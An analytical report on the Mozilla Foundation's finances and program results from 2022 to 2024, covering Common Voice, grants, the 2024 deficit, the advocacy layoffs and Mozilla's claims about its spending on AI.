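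Common Voice has the clearest connection to AI of any program in these years. Speech software works best in languages for which developers have many recordings, so speakers of smaller languages often get poor software or none. Volunteers help fill the gap by recording themselves reading sentences aloud, and the collection of recordings reached 100 languages in 2022. The Foundation spent $3.5 million of donors' money on the program over the two years.

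Surman cites Common Voice as proof that a global community can build training data that makes AI more inclusive. The collection proves that volunteers will contribute in many languages, but a language with a few hours of speech adds as much to the language count as one with thousands. Comparing how well speech software works in a language with and without the recordings would give better evidence that they make AI more inclusive.

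The 2024 slides also list uses of the Kiswahili recordings. Developers had used them to launch four apps in Kenya, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo, including a chatbot with advice for farmers. Common Voice had also added spoken prompts so that people who can't read could contribute. Of everything the Foundation reported for 2023, these apps come closest to the 2020 white paper's goal of products for people the market had ignored. The slides don't include the number of people who used the apps.

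The Mozilla Technology Fund pays for open-source tools that make AI less biased or easier to inspect. The Foundation says in its 2022 return that the fund launched that year, although its 2021 return already lists grants under the same name. The 2024 slides combine the fund with other technical awards and report over $1.3 million in 2023, which paid for "25 AI technologies". "Technologies" is a generous term, because the one example, from the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, is a legal licence that lets a community control how others use its language data. The licence is relevant to AI and may be valuable.

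One of the Foundation's 2022 targets for this work was a 25% increase in press mentions of the bias-reduction projects it supported. Meeting this target would show that the projects had become better known, which can help them find users, but not that they had reduced bias in any system.

The slides include more detail about shortfalls than the published reports. Their overview says two researchers, Abeba Birhane and Deb Raji, "developed" a toolkit for auditing AI systems, but a results table gives the auditing project half marks because its report was late and implementation had yet to begin. The Foundation had also planned to publish guidelines on open data sets but didn't have the staff to do so. In the annual report, Surman writes only that "some of the things we tried didn't go anywhere", without naming any of them.

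The Foundation's best evidence of influence in 2023 is that policymakers cited its work. US Senator Ed Markey cited its research on cars in a letter asking 14 carmakers about their data practices. The European Commission cited the Foundation nine times in a report on researchers' access to data from large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. Citations show more than petition signatures can, because they show that a policymaker read the work and found it useful, but they don't show that a law or product changed. The Commission's report also summarised responses to a public call for evidence, so an organisation that sent a detailed response could expect to appear in it.

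## 2024 and its report: direct grants fall and the Foundation runs a deficit

In 2024 the Foundation spent $4.0 million more than it took in, its first deficit since 2017. Its total expenses rose 3%, but grants fell sharply. In the group's audited accounts, the line for grants and fellowships dropped 66%, from $6.388 million to $2.192 million. The tax data on ProPublica cover the Foundation alone:

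| | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $64,660,933 | $37,165,545 | −43% |
| Program service revenue (mostly licence royalties) | $19,254,387 | $23,896,509 | +24% |
| Donations and outside grants | $7,821,194 | $6,513,893 | −17% |
| Investment income | $37,574,982 | $6,847,292 | −82% |
| Total expenses | $39,845,284 | $41,199,350 | +3% |
| Surplus or deficit | $24,815,649 | −$4,033,805 | |
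| Net assets at year end | $117,957,756 | $117,547,596 | −0.3% |

### Revenue without a large dividend

Investment income fell by $30.7 million, more than the total drop in revenue. Most of the 2023 amount was a dividend from the Corporation, according to *Behind Mozilla's finances*, a Libre News article based partly on that year's tax return. This agrees with the estimate of about $33 million from the audited accounts. Investment income in 2024 could have included at most a few million dollars in dividends.

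Without investment income, the Foundation's expenses exceeded its revenue by $10.9 million in 2024, slightly less than the $12.8 million gap in 2023, which the dividend had covered. The 2024 deficit therefore wasn't a sudden change in the Foundation's ordinary finances.

Program service revenue made up 79% of revenue excluding investment income, but not all of it was royalties. BohwaZ, a pseudonymous blogger who read the 2024 return, wrote that licence revenue had grown by $3 million. That would put royalties at about $21.6 million, or 71% of revenue excluding investment income, up from 69% in 2023. The rest of the increase in program service revenue may have come from services the Foundation provided to its companies, since it had recently updated those agreements to cover its costs more accurately.

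The royalty rose in 2024, probably because the Corporation paid the Foundation a larger share of the group's search royalties from Firefox, about 4.3% instead of 3.7%. Those search royalties grew by less than 1%, too little to explain the increase.

BohwaZ also found that the return listed almost $11 million in spending on "advocating for 'trustworthy AI'", but didn't say which program heading it was under. If it was leadership development, spending under that heading fell by more than a third from $17.2 million in 2023, which would fit the fall in grants, but if it was movement building, spending rose by about three quarters.

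### Fewer and smaller grants

Grantable lists 18 itemised grants to US organisations in 2024, worth $712,000, compared with 41 worth $3.8 million in 2023. The average grant fell from about $92,000 to $40,000. The US grants leave at most $1.5 million of the group's 2024 total for individuals and foreign recipients. The Foundation alone gave such recipients $2.2 million in 2023.

Even if the Foundation made all of the group's grants, they were only 5% of its expenses in 2024, down from 15% in 2023 and 19% in 2021. It spent $3.3 million on executive pay, one and a half times the grant total.

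The remaining US grants were more clearly for AI work than in earlier years. Columbia University received $100,000 for research on transparency and accountability in AI and $50,000 for a meeting on openness in AI. Another $110,000 went through the nonprofit Aspiration to the AI Now Institute, a research group, for work on AI companies' business models and a policy tracker. Together these grants were 37% of the US total. Five universities received $49,000 each to renew their part in the Responsible Computing Challenge.

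### Possible causes of the fall

Grants to US organisations were high in 2019, at $3.1 million, and have alternated between low and high years since. The table compares them with the group's total grants to all recipients.

| $ million | US grants itemised by the Foundation | Group's total for grants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| 2021 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| 2022 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
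| 2023 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| 2024 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The alternation probably reflects rounds of awards. Adelphi and Bucknell universities, for example, each received $150,000 for responsible computing in 2023, about three times what each university that renewed in 2024 received. But in the earlier low years, other grants made up the difference and the group's total stayed above $5 million. In 2024 US grants and other grants both fell, so timing can explain much of the drop in US grants but not the drop in the total.

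The Foundation doesn't seem to have planned the cut. In the February slides for Mozilla Foundation's *Program Board Meeting* (2024), staff proposed doubling the more than $1.3 million in technical funding they had awarded in 2023, to at least $2.6 million. That is more than the group's entire grant total for 2024. They also planned to extend the Responsible Computing Challenge to Ghana and South Africa. The slides are probably genuine, because Mozilla's *Board* page lists a public presentation from the same month with a matching title.

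Money was already short in December, when the slides in Mozilla Foundation's *MoFo Programs Year in Review* (2023) mentioned cost controls "in response to slower than expected fundraising". By February, staff had lowered the fundraising target for 2023 to 2025 from $44.1 million to $30.4 million, with most of the reduction in money from institutions. They still budgeted to raise $10.3 million in 2024, but the Foundation received $6.5 million, its lowest total since 2012. Outside donors had paid for much of the Responsible Computing Challenge in 2023, so a shortage of donations could quickly reduce grants.

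A change of strategy under Nabiha Syed, who became executive director in April, may have added to the fall. The board planned to review the programs in September, and Syed might well have held back new awards before reorganising the grantmaking teams. This is an inference from the dates, because Mozilla's list of public board presentations ends in February 2024, before Syed arrived.

Some of the money went to staff and directors. Wages other than executive pay rose by $1.2 million, though some of that may have been severance. The Foundation also paid its outside directors about $410,000, up from $258,000 in 2023 and nothing in 2021. But costs other than wages, executive pay and grants rose by at least $3.9 million. These costs include benefits, contractors, events and technology. In February, staff wrote that they were "feeling the strain" of supporting the other Mozilla organisations as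 well as their own programs, so work for the wider group may account for part of the rise.

Weak fundraising and a low year for US awards are the best-supported explanations. Severance can't have been the main cause, because wages rose much less than grants fell.

### The end of the advocacy division

On 30 October 2024, Syed told staff by email that the Foundation was laying off the teams behind advocacy and global programs, according to a TechCrunch report that The Libre News summarised. The cut was 30% of the workforce, which The Libre News estimated at about 20 people, based on the 66 employees in the 2023 return. The number may have been higher, because the Foundation also hired staff abroad through an outside employment company.

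The Foundation's communications chief, Brandon Borrman, said that advocacy remained "a central tenet" of its work and that the other teams would take it on. In the new structure, described on Mozilla's *Foundation* wiki page, updated in 2025, grantmaking and education are in Syed's office and public mobilisation is in the fundraising department. No team has advocacy in its name. Staff can still campaign, but they have to balance campaigns with their team's other work, and no senior manager now has advocacy as their main job.

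The closure came soon after the advocacy team said in its February slides that its work had found an "enduring" home in Mozilla's new brand. The team spent nearly 90% of its budget on core staff, so closing it cut spending on salaries rather than grants. If the staff who left earned average pay, the Foundation would save about $4.4 million a year, mostly from 2025 onwards.

The layoffs could also reduce donations, because the advocacy team ran the appeals that brought in $3.45 million from individual supporters in 2023. Staff had found that more campaigning led directly to more giving. In the French campaign against browser censorship, about 20,000 people took action after seeing an advertisement in Firefox, and a quarter of them became donors.

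### The claim of $125 million

Mozilla published *State of Mozilla 2025* in January 2026 with the 2024 accounts. Its financial chapter, *Investing in a rebel alliance*, reports $125 million "invested in philanthropic programs since 2020".

The Foundation's expenses for 2020 to 2024 totaled $152.8 million, so if the claim is right, 82% of that spending was philanthropic. Program spending was a smaller share of expenses in every year with a published breakdown, at 73% in both 2021 and 2022 and 65% in 2023.

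Program spending in those three years was $65.1 million. To reach $125 million by the end of 2024, the Foundation would have needed to spend another $59.9 million on programs in 2020 and 2024, but its total expenses in those two years, including management and fundraising, were $59.4 million. If programs made up 65% to 73% of those expenses, the five-year total would be $104 million to $108 million.

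Mozilla may have included 2025, since the report came out after that year had ended. Another $17 million to $21 million of program spending would then be enough, which is plausible for an organisation of this size. Mozilla doesn't give an end date or define "philanthropic programs".

Direct grants from 2020 to 2024 came to at most $23.3 million, less than a fifth of the $125 million. "Invested" can fairly describe paying staff to run programs, but many readers will take it to mean money given away.

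### A fifth of $650 million

Mozilla expects to spend about $650 million across all its organisations in 2026, with around 80% going to core products such as Firefox and Thunderbird and 20% to "trustworthy, open source AI". The AI share is about $130 million, three times the Foundation's entire expenses in 2024.

The $130 million covers AI features in products, investments in start-ups, tools for developers, grants, fellowships and community programs. Mozilla doesn't break it down further. If grants stayed at the 2024 level, they would make up less than 2% of the total. The plan can't be compared with the 2019 target of about 60%, because that target applied only to the Foundation's movement-building programs.

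The same chapter describes Mozilla as focusing its "~$1.4B in reserves" on shifting power away from the largest technology companies. Most of these reserves belong to the Corporation, and the Foundation's net assets are about 8% of the total. The reserves also have to protect Firefox and the other businesses against a loss of income, so they aren't a budget for AI. At the planned rate of spending, they would last a little over two years.

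### Claimed results become harder to check

In *What we're building*, the chapter on its organisations' work, Mozilla says that in 2025 the Foundation's programs launched a technology incubator, involved artists and other creative people in debates about where AI should go, and attracted an "unprecedented wave" of donations from ordinary supporters. The incubator seems to be Democracy x AI, which Grantable describes as a program for AI tools that protect and improve democracy.

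These claims give readers less to check than those in earlier reports. For 2019 and 2020, Mozilla named companies that had changed a product and counted the people who signed its petitions. In the 2023 report, it gave the number of teachers and students in the Responsible Computing Challenge. Those details were weak evidence of impact, but readers could at least ask what had caused a product change or what the students had learned. The 2025 claims include no company, law or finished project. Giving pays for the programs and isn't a result of them.

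They also describe the year after the one the accounts cover. The text of the 2024 return partly covers the missing year. Grantable's summary mentions research on openness in AI and on AI's environmental effects, and work with policymakers in the United States, Britain and the EU. The summary contains no evidence that this work changed a policy or product.

Mozilla has also adopted a "double bottom line" to judge its decisions by both mission and money. One of the mission goals is for people to "have easy access to AI that is open and puts humanity first". The published version has no target numbers or dates, and none of its goals measures what grants or fellowships achieve.

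### Dependence on Google's search payments

The Foundation's royalty depends on the Corporation's search deals. Google almost certainly provided more than four fifths of the group's customer revenue each year from 2020 to 2023. If the royalty stays at about 4.3% of search income, a 10% fall in that income would cost the Foundation about $2.1 million a year, nearly as much as the group's total grants in 2024.

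A US court could have ended the payments. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. The Justice Department then asked the court to ban such payments. A ban would have removed most of the Corporation's revenue. The Libre News overstated the effect as a "complete loss of income", since the company also sells advertising and subscriptions.

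Mehta refused to ban the payments in September 2025 but prohibited exclusive deals, and the final terms limit default agreements to one year. Google appealed in January 2026 and the government in February. The Corporation can still sell Google the default position, but it has to renegotiate every year, which makes the Foundation's income harder to predict.

Some of the Foundation's $117.5 million in net assets is tied up in its companies, so its available reserves are smaller than that. In the February 2024 budget, staff expected the programs to have $57.1 million of their own at the end of the year, enough for about 21 months of planned spending.

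### Signs of the Foundation's plans after 2024

As of October 2026, the latest return in Grantable's records was for 2024. The 2025 return wasn't yet due, so there were no 2025 grant totals to show whether giving had recovered.

Fellowships, at least, have new money from the Ford Foundation, whose *Core Support for the Mozilla Fellowships Program* (2025) grant provides $3 million for August 2025 to July 2028. Spread evenly, that is $1 million a year, equal to almost half of the group's grants in 2024, though it can also pay for the staff who run the program. Mozilla Foundation's *What We Fund* page describes a 2025 group of Mozilla Fellows and a 2024 group placed with civil society organisations, and now lists the Africa Innovation Mradi among past programs.
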